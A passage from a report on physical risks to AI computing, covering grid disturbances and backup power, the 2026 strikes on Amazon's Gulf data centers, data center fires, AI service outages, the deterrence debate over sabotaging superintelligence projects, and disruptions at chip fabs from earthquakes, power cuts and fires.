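In Epoch AI's inventory, cooling and other non-computing equipment account for about 23 percent of power capacity, which would be 2,300 MW of the 10,000 MW at PJM's existing sites. If extra UPS capacity cost $500 per kilowatt, an assumed figure, protecting all of this equipment would cost roughly $1.2 billion. That is only about 2 percent of Swiss Re Institute's upper figure for replacing one of the largest AI campuses, though working inside running data centers could raise the cost considerably.

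Counting schemes are harder to defend on cost. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia (2026) argues that operators should retire schemes that keep a campus off the grid for hours. Savalia is an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services but writes in a personal capacity. He accepts that some sites need only different settings, while others need design changes that take years. He also asks utilities to publish the timing of their attempts to restore lines, because data center engineers cannot plan around a sequence they have not seen.

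### The Iberian blackout and generator fuel

If rising voltage spread far enough, it could also bring down the grid that the data centers need. High voltage caused such a collapse in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, although data centers did not start it. European investigators found that power plants disconnected as voltage climbed. Some had been helping to hold voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and made more plants disconnect. The peninsula lost power within about half a minute. Portugal's grid was back around midnight, and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 a.m., nearly 16 hours after the collapse.

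Large data center operators reported that they kept running on generators, but many local users could not reach them. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic, saw traffic fall by about 80 percent in Spain and 90 percent in Portugal within five hours, as homes lost power and mobile phone masts ran out of battery charge. The data centers could still serve customers abroad.

Data centers commonly store enough diesel for one to three days. Uptime's certification standard requires at least 12 hours, so a Spanish site with only that minimum could have run out before grid power returned. The August 2003 blackout in the Northeast and Midwest of the United States lasted longer and left some places without power for four days.

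Keeping generators fueled would be difficult in a cluster as large as Northern Virginia's. Diesel generators burn about a quarter of a liter for each kilowatt-hour. If the 3,869 MW of load that left Dominion's grid in July 2026 had stayed on generators, they would have burned almost a million liters an hour, or about 700 tanker loads a day. Hospitals, water plants and phone companies would need fuel from the same depots, some of which would need generators to run their pumps.

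Stored fuel helps less at large AI campuses that don't have enough generators to cover peak demand. A campus with generators for a fifth of its chips would lose most of its computing capacity within minutes of a blackout, however much diesel it had. It might also be among the last customers to get power back. Operators restore a grid by starting power plants and adding small blocks of demand to match their output, so a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to reconnect until much of the grid is working.

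### Forecast shortages in PJM

Generation shortages are easier to manage than a sudden collapse because operators can usually anticipate them. If supply still falls short, operators cut off some customers for minutes or hours to protect the rest. NERC's assessment published in January 2026 found an elevated or high risk of insufficient supply in 13 of 23 North American areas over five years, with parts of the mid-Atlantic at high risk from 2029.

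PJM expects its peak demand to grow by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with roughly 30 GW of that coming from data centers. POWER Magazine reports that PJM's latest auction, in which power plants commit to being available in 2028–29, ended 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. That requirement includes reserves for breakdowns and extreme weather, so missing it makes power cuts more likely but not certain.

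The forecasts are also unstable. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 MW of additional capacity as a backstop. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said in November that the amount could fall to as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers. A projected shortfall that can shrink by about 90% when companies revise their plans is poor evidence that a blackout is coming.

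As a worst case, suppose PJM is short by the full 6,831 MW for 50 hours in a year and cuts all of it from its 10,000 MW of large computing sites, none of which has backup power. Those sites would lose two thirds of their power during the cuts, but only about 0.4 percent of their computing over the year. Training runs could easily tolerate that loss. Services that people use during a summer afternoon would be disrupted more, because the cuts would probably come when electricity demand was highest.

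Data center generators could cover some of the shortage. PJM issued two warnings in July 2026 about the emergency use of backup generators (PJM, 2026). Running them during a heat wave would protect other customers but use up diesel that the sites might need if a blackout followed.

### Gas turbines and shared pipelines

Long waits for grid connections have led some AI companies to build their own power plants. Examples include the turbines in Memphis and Abilene and the gas plants that the pipeline company Williams committed in 2025 to building for Meta in New Albany, Ohio. On-site power can keep a campus running through a regional blackout if the plant can start and run without the grid and its gas supply is not interrupted.

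Spare turbines protect against breakdowns. Suppose a campus needs ten turbines and has thirteen, the low end of the IEA's 30 to 70 percent surplus. If each turbine is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, fewer than ten will be running for about 27 hours a year. With seventeen turbines, that falls to less than a minute. But spare turbines don't help if the gas supply fails, because they all depend on it. A two-day pipeline interruption would leave the campus short of power for longer than a typical year of breakdowns would with only thirteen turbines.

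Gas is also much harder to store on site than diesel. A campus drawing one gigawatt from efficient turbines burns nearly 6 million cubic meters a day, far more than an ordinary tank can hold. Operators can install turbines that also run on diesel, but they then face the same refueling problem as other sites that rely on diesel.

Cold weather can cut gas and electricity supplies across several states. Failures in the two systems overlapped during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, as they had in the Texas freeze of 2021. At the worst point, PJM lost about 47,000 MW of generation, most of it gas-fired. Some plants had frozen equipment and others could not get fuel. Production in the Utica shale, a gas field centered on eastern Ohio, fell by about half. Even with separate turbines, campuses in central Ohio could lose power together in a similar storm.

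A more independent arrangement would combine a grid connection with on-site gas turbines and some stored diesel. The campus could then use grid power if a gas pipeline burst, or the turbines if a transmission line were damaged. In a severe freeze, both the grid and the turbines may fail, leaving the campus with only what its diesel generators can power.

### Waiting for a large transformer

Most blackouts end within hours or days because the equipment survives. Replacing a large transformer can take much longer. Transformers change the voltage of electricity as it passes between transmission lines and local networks or data center campuses. Large ones can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build them to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that in the second quarter of 2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect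 power plants to the grid.

Grids keep spare routes and some spare transformers, so engineers can usually restore power after losing one transformer without waiting two and a half years for its replacement. When a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in London in March 2025, Heathrow Airport closed for most of a day, but engineers restored supplies within two days by using other equipment. The long wait for a replacement becomes a serious problem if an event destroys several transformers at once, or if a campus uses a transformer design that no nearby spare can replace.

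A campus owner can also buy a spare transformer. A large one costs perhaps $5 million to $10 million, which is at most 0.1% of the cost of a $10 billion campus. The owner would need to store it far enough from the working transformers that one fire could not destroy them all, and installing it after an earthquake would still require a crew and heavy transport.

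## Records of data centers lost to fire, failure and attack

Unlike most blackouts, a fire or a missile can destroy a data center's servers and the data on them. Few such losses have detailed public records. Amazon's loss of capacity in the Gulf in 2026 is the most severe at a large cloud company.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

The strikes began on March 1, 2026, as Iran retaliated for a joint US-Israeli military campaign. At about 4:30 p.m. local time, "objects" hit an Amazon data center in the UAE and started a fire, according to the company's first notice, quoted by 404 Media. Firefighters cut power to the building and its backup generators. Drones also hit a second UAE site, and a strike near a site in Bahrain damaged it.

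By the next day, two of the UAE region's three zones were badly impaired and one of Bahrain's three had no power. Amazon reported structural damage and, in some buildings, water damage from firefighting. The third UAE zone kept running but was little help to customers who weren't already using it. TahawulTech reports that for a time customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region.

On March 2, Amazon suggested that customers consider moving their work out of the Middle East, and soon began to "strongly recommend" it. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on March 23, according to The National's *Live updates* (2026). At the start of April, the Financial Times reported another Iranian strike on Amazon's Bahrain operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Amazon lost a second Bahrain zone that month, and with it the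 whole region.

MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) covers the same weeks from the perspective of an Amazon customer, a database company that runs much of its service on Amazon's cloud. On April 1, MongoDB told its own customers that its Bahrain systems had stopped working and that they had no way to recover data stored only there. In September it closed the incident on its status page, but said it was only tidying the page and the outage was continuing.

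Iran said on July 21 that it had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain infrastructure with cruise missiles. Satellite images reviewed by Bloomberg showed damage at two sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. BTW Media notes that Amazon's Bahrain region was already down, so the July strikes caused no new outage, though they may have made rebuilding harder.

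Amazon's forecasts grew steadily worse:

| Date in 2026 | What Amazon told customers to expect |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Several hours to reconnect the first UAE zone |
| March 2 | At least a day to restore power in Bahrain, then a "prolonged" recovery in both regions |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | No recovery of data held only in Bahrain or only in one UAE zone |

In its September statement, Amazon said it was still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones and was replacing damaged equipment. But it listed all three UAE zones as affected, including the one that had been working normally in March. Markovic reports that Amazon promised news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. On November 18, Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which copies Amazon's status page, still showed the September statement as the latest update.

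Amazon says most customers had re-established their operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. That is plausible, but Amazon gave no figures, and a count of customers doesn't measure how much data each one lost or how long each took to move. Customers in Bahrain also had about a month between the loss of the first zone and the loss of the region, a warning that an earthquake would not give, and Amazon says most of them left during that time.

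Amazon has apparently not disclosed how many AI chips the damaged sites held. Both regions mainly served ordinary cloud customers, so the loss of AI capacity was probably small.

### Why several zones failed together

Amazon spaced its zones to survive accidents, but an attacker can choose to hit several. If all of a company's sites are within the attacker's range, a deliberate attack on them pushes β in the beta-factor model toward 1, however far apart they are.

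The software also needed more than one working zone. Many distributed databases keep a copy of the data in each of three zones and accept a change only once two copies have recorded it. If one zone fails, the other two still form a majority. If two fail, the database stops accepting changes even if the third copy is intact, because the missing copies may have recorded something different. DynamoDB, one of the Amazon services that failed in the UAE, works this way.

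Within days, engineers changed the software of S3, Amazon's file storage service, so that customers could save and retrieve new files, but many older files remained unavailable until Amazon could repair the buildings. S3 splits files into coded pieces and spreads them over several zones, and losing two zones probably left too few pieces to rebuild some files. Nath and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared split files with full copies.

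Damage to one zone could also affect the rest of its region. On March 2, Kong, a software company, tried to move its service from the damaged Bahrain zone to the other two. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that critical Amazon services were not responding anywhere in the region, although only one zone had been physically damaged by then. Kong restored a read-only version of its service that day, but customers still couldn't change their settings.

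Repairs were so slow that zones hit at different times were out of service together. If Amazon had restored the first Bahrain zone within days, as it originally hoped, the region would still have had two working zones after losing another in April. But crews could not safely rebuild under fire. A long conflict therefore undermines redundancy both by causing more damage and by delaying repairs.

Customers had to arrange their own backups in other countries, which some were not legally allowed to do. Christian suggests that governments may eventually have to amend their data residency laws to allow foreign copies. An encrypted backup abroad seems a small concession compared with losing the records, although a government that fears foreign courts or spies may disagree.

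### Fires in Strasbourg, Pangyo and Daejeon

Accidental fires have caused similar losses. Just before 1 a.m. on March 10, 2021, a fire broke out among the batteries and power converters of a five-story data center in Strasbourg owned by OVHcloud, a French cloud company. The local fire service reported that the building had no automatic extinguishing system and no master switch for the electricity, and that crews needed about three hours to cut the power. The fire destroyed the building and several rooms of the one next door.

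Two more buildings on the campus survived, but OVHcloud had to switch them off, and they stayed off for more than a week. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, counted 3.6 million websites offline. Many owners restored their sites elsewhere from backups, but others had no backup or had one on the same campus. One French business had paid OVHcloud for a backup service, then learned that OVHcloud had kept the copy in the building that burned. In 2023 a court in Lille ordered OVHcloud to pay the business damages.

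OVHcloud builds its own servers, and it could make thousands of replacements within weeks from ordinary parts. Few AI companies would have that advantage, because an operator that lost a hall of AI accelerators would have to wait in line for new ones.

A battery fire in October 2022 at a data center in Pangyo, south of Seoul, comes close to a controlled comparison because the site housed servers for South Korea's two largest internet companies. Naver restored its services within 12 hours. Kakao, whose messaging app nearly every Korean uses, needed more than 127 hours. According to the government's investigation, Kakao had servers in other places but kept the tools for switching work over to them only in Pangyo, so the spare servers were of little use.

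Three years later, a battery fire disabled the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon. On September 26, 2025, workers were preparing to move backup batteries away from the servers, partly as a fire precaution, when one ignited. The fire took 22 hours to put out and destroyed 96 government systems. Staff shut down more than 500 others because the building could no longer cool them. The final count of affected systems was 709. Citizens lost access to mobile identity cards, post office banking and many online permits.

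The government restored the most urgent services within days, but restoring half of the systems took more than three weeks, and restoring all of them took about three months. It permanently lost 858 terabytes of civil servants' working files. The files were on a shared drive used by about 125,000 officials, which had no outside backup because the government considered it too large to copy. A backup center in another city had been under development for years but was not yet in service.

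| Loss | Time to recovery | Data lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, 2021 | Over a week for undamaged buildings; OVHcloud never restored the one that burned | Customers' data with no surviving copy |
| Pangyo, 2022 | Up to 12 hours for Naver, 127 for Kakao | No large loss reported |
| Daejeon, 2025 | Days for urgent systems, about three months for the last | 858 terabytes |
| Amazon in the Gulf, 2026 | Incomplete after more than eight months | Data held only in Bahrain or in one UAE zone |

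All three fires started in equipment meant to keep the servers running through a power failure. That matters for the grid rules now under discussion, because extending battery protection to cooling equipment would put more batteries on every campus. Operators can limit the danger by housing batteries in separate structures.

In most of these cases, the fire shut down far more computing than it destroyed. Only about one in seven of the affected systems in Daejeon were in the fire. The rest relied on the same cooling and power, or could not restart until firefighters allowed the electricity back on. A damage curve that estimates lost computing from the area burned would badly underestimate the outage, although undamaged machines return to service sooner.

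### The October 2025 outage in Virginia

In the best-known cloud outage of recent years, a software fault disrupted Amazon's Northern Virginia region for about 15 hours on October 20, 2025. The region's buildings, servers and power supply stayed in working order, so the outage is relevant here only because it showed how many services elsewhere depended on that one region.

Amazon says the failure began in the internet's address system, which translates a service's name into the numerical address of a machine. Amazon runs several copies of a program that keeps these addresses up to date for its database service, DynamoDB. One copy fell behind and applied an old set of addresses. Another then deleted that set as out of date, which left DynamoDB's entry blank. The database was still running, but other software could no longer find it.

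Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the outage continued because other Amazon systems relied on DynamoDB. The system that assigns customers to physical servers had lost track of many machines and became overloaded trying to check them all at once. Customers had trouble starting new servers until the afternoon. An operator recovering from a physical loss could face a similar delay, since thousands of customers would try to restart at once in whichever region still worked.

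Organizations far from Virginia also reported disruption, including Lloyds Bank and the tax authority in Britain, the messaging service Signal and the AI search company Perplexity. Some ran their own servers in the region or bought services from a supplier that did. Amazon also handled certain worldwide functions from Virginia, including changes to the permissions that control who may use an account, so a customer with servers only in Frankfurt could be unable to change those permissions.

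Estimates of the cost vary widely. Bisnow's *Iran's Data Center Drone Strikes Preview Peril Ahead For Big Tech* puts the loss at over $1 billion and the number of websites taken offline at 6.5 million, but gives no source for either figure. The website figure looks like a misreading, since the outage tracker Downdetector counted about 6.5 million user reports about just over 1,000 companies in the first hours. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. Insurance policies often pay nothing for the first several hours of an outage, so insured losses would be well below the total.

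### What happens when AI services go down

At least one large AI outage had a physical cause. On December 26, 2024, a power failure at a Microsoft data center in Texas took down ChatGPT and other OpenAI services for several hours. At the worst point, more than 90 percent of requests failed. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions and presumably had some spare chips, but switching to the copies required manual work by the cloud provider, which took hours at OpenAI's scale.

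A routine update, rather than a building or power failure, caused a longer outage in June 2025 by cutting many of OpenAI's AI servers off from the network. Errors continued for more than ten hours, and about a third of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak.

When a chatbot fails, its users usually turn first to another one, which can overload that service too. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity all had trouble, and TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two. Neither Anthropic nor Perplexity confirmed this. If TechCrunch was right, competing services can fail together even when they share no building or power line. The loss of a large campus would have much the same effect, but for longer.

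Economists have used outages to estimate what people lose without AI. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with recent news, which suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. Less trading isn't obviously harmful, though, because some of those investors may have been better off waiting.

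ChatGPT was unavailable for longer in Italy, where the data protection authority had it blocked for most of April 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half over two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading the block rose. A later version of their study, with more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

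Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterward. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, although patients and workloads could also have changed. If skills do fade this way, a hospital that relies on its staff to take over when AI is unavailable may have less protection than its managers expect.

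These cases are thin evidence for estimating the harm from a large loss of AI capacity. The outages lasted hours, and the Italian ban didn't affect other AI services or other countries, so none of these cases forced a large number of users to go without AI for weeks. Most of the data also comes from 2023 to 2025, when people relied on AI for much less than they do now. No public body seems to keep a register of AI outages and their consequences, as aviation authorities do for accidents. The lack of documented deaths or serious injuries is therefore only weak evidence that a large loss would be safe.

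The Gulf strikes provide little evidence on this point. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, cites reports that the US military used Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence work during the war. It is unknown whether the strikes interrupted any of that work.

### Warnings about attacks on American data centers

In November 2025, four months before the Gulf strikes, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank, warned in *Data Centers at Risk* that American data centers were dangerously exposed. The report argued that military and intelligence agencies depend on the same commercial clouds as everyone else, so an outage at one data center could weaken the armed forces. In a passage quoted by Bisnow, it called failure to treat data centers as national defense assets "a strategic blind spot". The institute wanted defense planners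 to rehearse losing computing power, as they rehearse shortages of fuel and munitions.

The institute was right that a government at war might attack commercial data centers. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was targeted for supporting American military activity, and Kahn reports that the strikes are believed to be the first deliberate air attack on data centers. But the strikes happened during a war and within easy reach of Iran, so they are weak evidence about the odds of an attack in Ohio or Texas.

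The Gulf strikes are also weak evidence that losing one data center would cripple a military. An Air Force contractor quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* said the Pentagon keeps its more sensitive cloud work in facilities in the United States, though the strikes may have affected some contractors' data. Bisnow describes the economic disruption in the Gulf as minor. Its warning of much worse disruption in Virginia relies partly on the unsupported claim about 70 percent of internet traffic.

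Attacks on American electrical substations have caused short outages. One in Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022 cut power to about 45,000 customers for up to four days. After an attack near San Jose, California, in 2013, the utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, although repairs took 27 days. A data center with enough generators and fuel deliveries could have kept running through either attack.

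Governments and companies have begun to discuss physical protection. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that companies expanding in the Gulf may need missile defenses for their data centers. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting some data centers underground. It also reports that OpenAI has still not signed a lease at a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE, where it was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. The strikes may have contributed to the delay, but the project had already gone ten months without a lease when they began.

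### Vulnerability as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the vulnerability of data centers could prevent a reckless race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

They argue that a country that alone controlled a superintelligence might dominate all others, and one that lost control of it might endanger everyone, so rivals have strong reasons to stop such a project before it succeeds. Rivals could probably sabotage it, because large AI projects depend on facilities that are easy to find and damage. Knowing this, no government would expect its own bid for dominance to succeed, so none would make one. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with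 the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They also recommend building large AI data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Critics have focused on the differences between AI and nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that a missile launch is unmistakable, but no clear event marks the start of a bid for superintelligence. A saboteur also cannot be sure of stopping an AI project, whereas a nuclear power can be confident that its retaliation would be devastating. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that governments would need to agree on earlier and clearer limits, because by the time a rival noticed AI rapidly improving itself, it might be too late to act.

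Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that a government that watches data centers could miss a breakthrough that needed little computing, or mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance and attack it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not require perfect information and that the alternatives to it look worse. Their reply answers Arnold's first worry better than his second. A rival that might be caught has reason to hold back, but better deterrence does not protect a company whose harmless project a government has misread.

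It is also uncertain how long an attack would delay a project, but the growth of AI computing capacity allows a rough estimate. Suppose a developer's computing power would normally grow 2.6-fold a year, and it loses half of its chips but receives all of its later orders on time. It returns to its former level when 2.6^*t* − 1 = 0.5, which gives *t* = 0.42 years, or about five months. If it lost every chip, recovery would take about nine months. Copies of the model stored elsewhere would survive in either case. The real delay could be longer because the developer would need buildings and power for the new chips. Repeated attacks could prolong the delay indefinitely, but on another country's territory they would amount to a war.

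Iran's strikes on Amazon also delayed work without ending it. They put the Bahrain region out of service for most of a year, but most customers were working elsewhere within weeks. An AI project that needs one enormous campus would be easier to stop than a cloud business with dozens of regions.

The deterrence argument therefore conflicts with almost every measure for reducing the risk of physical loss. Spreading chips over many regions, burying them or keeping spares would protect hospitals and banks that rely on AI, but would also make a dangerous project harder to interrupt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may be right that some mutual vulnerability restrains governments, but that is a poor reason to leave ordinary services exposed to hazards such as earthquakes, which deterrence cannot prevent. Governments could reduce the conflict by first protecting the capacity that serves critical users,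 since that takes far fewer chips than a leading training run.

### Estimating frequencies from a few cases

The cases above support fairly confident conclusions about how data centers fail and rough estimates of how long recovery takes. They can't be used to estimate the yearly odds of a failure, because investigators publish reports on disasters that millions of people noticed, while an operator that loses one hall and moves its customers elsewhere may never announce it.

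Any estimate of the risk depends heavily on how many serious fires go unreported. As a rough illustration, suppose the world had 10,000 sizable data centers from 2021 to 2025, or 50,000 data center years. If the three fires described here were the only serious ones, the yearly chance of a serious fire at each site would be about 1 in 17,000. If companies kept nine out of ten serious fires out of the news, it would be about 1 in 1,700. Neither figure necessarily applies to AI campuses, which are newer, larger and more densely packed with electrical equipment.

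The rate of attacks is even harder to estimate, because one war is too little data and the next will depend on political decisions that may differ from those behind the last. The evidence on recovery times is stronger, but the well-known cases are likely to be the slow ones. No fire or attack has destroyed a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators, so an estimate of the time needed to replace one has to rest on how quickly chip factories could supply the accelerators.

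## Records of interrupted chip production

A fab can lose weeks of output to a power disturbance that a data center's batteries would cover. In June 2019, the power failed for 13 minutes at Yokkaichi, the Japanese plant where Western Digital and the company now called Kioxia make flash memory. The plant took about a month to return to normal.

### Why short disturbances ruin wafers

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, usually 300 mm across, on which a fab makes many chips at once. The fab builds the chips in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch away part of the surface and add new material. An advanced processor takes hundreds of steps and about three months to make. Each layer must line up with the one below to within a few nanometers, roughly the width of a dozen silicon atoms.

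Shaking can knock a printing machine out of alignment or crack the quartz tubes and racks that hold wafers inside furnaces. In a power failure, wafers may sit too long in a furnace or an acid bath. The fans that push air through filters also stop, and a speck of dust smaller than a bacterium can ruin a chip. Batteries protect some machines, but a large fab can draw more than 100 megawatts, which is expensive to back up in full. Much of the damage is invisible, so engineers have to inspect wafers and test machines before restarting.

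### Losing wafers, machines or the building

Losing unfinished wafers is the mildest kind of loss. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day and takes 90 days to finish each one has 90,000 in progress. If an accident ruined them all and the fab restarted the next morning, it would still ship nothing for 90 days. Most accidents ruin only a small share. After an earthquake near Tainan in February 2016, TSMC expected to deliver about 100,000 wafers between 10 and 50 days late.

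Damaged machines can take months to replace. ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, ships about 50 a year. If an earthquake destroyed 25 of these machines, ASML would need about six months to build replacements at that rate, even if every other customer gave up its place in the queue.

A destroyed fab takes years to replace. TSMC began construction in Kumamoto, Japan, in April 2022 and volume production in December 2024. Its first Arizona fab took about three and a half years. Much of that time goes into installing and tuning the machines. In its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, TSMC reported that construction of its second Arizona fab was complete but that volume production would start only in the second half of 2027. The *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives a lead time of five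 to seven years, but that includes inventing a new manufacturing process, which a company rebuilding a fab for an existing process could skip.

The clearest recent example of a lost fab is Asahi Kasei's plant in Japan, which made chips for audio equipment and burned for more than three days in October 2020. Asahi Kasei turned to other companies' fabs for replacement chips, and many audio brands redesigned their products around rival parts. Nvidia's customers would find it harder to switch after a similar loss at TSMC, which also makes most rival accelerators.

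### Earthquakes at chip fabs

The table gives local shaking on the official scales of Taiwan and Japan, which are similar and run from 0 to 7. The last column shows TSMC's loss after insurance.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Shaking at worst-hit fabs | Wafers scrapped | Recovery | TSMC's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, September 1999 | 7.6 | 5, Hsinchu | Tens of thousands, all companies | Up to two weeks | Uncertain |
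| Taiwan, February 2016 | 6.4 | 5 or more, Tainan | No figure | 2–3 days for most machines | About NT$2.5 billion |
| Taiwan, April 2024 | 7.4 | About 5 | No figure | 3 days in worst-hit areas | About NT$3 billion |
| Taiwan, January 2025 | 6.4 | 5, Tainan | Most of 10,000–20,000, by press estimates | Within three weeks | NT$5.3 billion |
| Taiwan, December 2025 | 7.0 | 4, Hsinchu | No figure | About 2 days | No figure |
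| Kumamoto, Japan, July 2026 | 7.1 | Upper 5, Kikuyo | No figure | Within 7 days | No figure |

The power loss from Taiwan's 1999 earthquake did at least as much harm as the shaking. The earthquake disabled a switching station in central Taiwan that supplied the north, and Hsinchu's fabs went several days without full power. Memory chip prices jumped as buyers feared a shortage.

The April 2024 earthquake was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, but TSMC had 70 percent of its machines working again within 10 hours, according to Manufacturing Dive. The earthquake damaged a few machines, but no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The January 2025 earthquake was much smaller (magnitude 6.4 by Taiwan's measure, 6.0 by the US Geological Survey's) but cost more because it struck close to TSMC's Tainan fabs. TSMC (2025) reported no structural damage but had to scrap some wafers. It expected quarterly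 revenue near the bottom of its forecast range and left its forecast for the year unchanged.

Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* cites an estimate that the January 2025 earthquake may have affected 10,000 to 20,000 wafers. TSMC was processing about 37,000 a day, so even the higher figure was little more than half a day's output. The loss of NT$5.3 billion, about $160 million, equals $8,000 to $16,000 a wafer, which is plausible for unfinished advanced wafers. But the scrapped wafers could have been a small chip designer's entire supply of a product for months.

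Loss estimates from the first days after an earthquake deserve more caution. TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025) repeats a Taiwanese newspaper's report that the December 2025 earthquake could cost the chip industry tens of billions of Taiwan dollars. The same report describes the damage as less severe than in April 2024, when TSMC lost about NT$3 billion after insurance. An industry-wide total before insurance should be higher than that, but probably not by so much. TSMC's most advanced fabs in the south had only level 2 to 3 shaking and kept running.

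Better engineering explains part of this record. After 1999, fab owners anchored their machines more firmly, put dampers under sensitive ones and improved their power supplies. TSMC's loss was about 1.2 percent of its quarterly revenue in 2016, 0.4 percent in 2024 and 0.6 percent in 2025. The lower share is real progress, because the company had grown enormously since 2016 and its wafers had become far more valuable.

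But none of these earthquakes shook the fabs as strongly as Taiwan's hazard maps show is possible. Level 5 traditionally meant a peak acceleration of 80 to 250 centimeters per second squared. Taiwan's building code requires ordinary buildings near Hsinchu and Tainan to be designed for roughly 300, and an earthquake on a fault beside a science park could exceed that. Damage can also rise steeply once machines start to tip over or pipes break, so the trend in losses is not a reliable guide to what stronger shaking would do.

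On July 28, 2026, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake near the Japanese city of Kumamoto produced level 7 shaking, the top of Japan's scale, in two towns. Shaking reached upper 5 in Kikuyo, where TSMC has its fab, according to Chen's *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto* (2026). TSMC shut the plant temporarily, and an analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* (2026) expected little financial effect. The fab was fully back to normal by August 4, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026).

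In April 2016, an earthquake of almost the same magnitude shook Kikuyo at lower 6, one step higher on Japan's scale. Sony's fab there, which makes camera sensors, needed about five weeks to restart wafer processing and about three months to regain full output. The comparison is not exact because Sony's building was older than TSMC's, but three months is still a better guess than three days for a direct hit on Tainan. If such an earthquake stopped all production of AI chips for three months, the world's AI capacity would fall about 17 percent below its expected level, at the growth rate used earlier. The real shortfall would be smaller, because Phoenix and some fabs elsewhere in Taiwan would keep working.

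### Power cuts and fires

Fabs recover slowly even from an orderly shutdown. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, Austin's electric utility ordered Samsung, NXP and Infineon to stop their fabs to save power for homes. Electricity returned within days, but Samsung did not restore normal production until the end of March. The company estimated the damage at about 71,000 wafers and 300 billion to 400 billion won (roughly $270 million to $360 million). NXP lost about a month of output. Phone makers ran short of radio chips from Samsung's plant, and the stoppages at NXP and Infineon worsened a chip shortage that was already closing car factories.

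The Japanese company Renesas has lost production at its Naka plant, northeast of Tokyo, to an earthquake and a fire. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011 damaged the building and its machines. Renesas first expected to restart in July, but carmakers and equipment suppliers sent up to 2,500 workers a day to help, which allowed it to resume some production on June 1. Output returned to its pre-earthquake level around the end of September. Naka made a large share of the small control chips in the world's cars, and carmakers on several continents cut production, though they were also short of other Japanese parts.

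Ten years later, an electrical fault in one machine at Naka started a fire that burned about 600 square meters, or 5 percent of the clean room. Soot and smoke spread much farther and, as with the data center fires, the lost capacity was out of proportion to the burned area. The production line stopped for four weeks and took about three months to recover fully.

In September 2013, a fire broke out at the Wuxi, China, plant of SK Hynix, one of the companies that now dominate high-bandwidth memory. The plant made about half of the company's main memory chips, and prices of such chips for immediate delivery rose by about a fifth within days. SK Hynix shifted some work to South Korea and took several months to restore Wuxi. Moving work between plants would help less if an earthquake hit South Korea today, because the company makes its high-bandwidth memory at Korean sites close to each other.

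Whether a fab can recover the output lost in a short stoppage also depends on its spare capacity. After the 2025 earthquake, TSMC worked to make up the lost production. A half-empty fab can catch up by running extra wafers, but a full one has to delay another customer's order. By April 2026, TSMC was describing its supply as very tight and converting 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer chips. The ability to convert machines could help TSMC move work after a partial loss, but machines that are already busy offer little immediate relief.

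### The quartz mines at Spruce Pine

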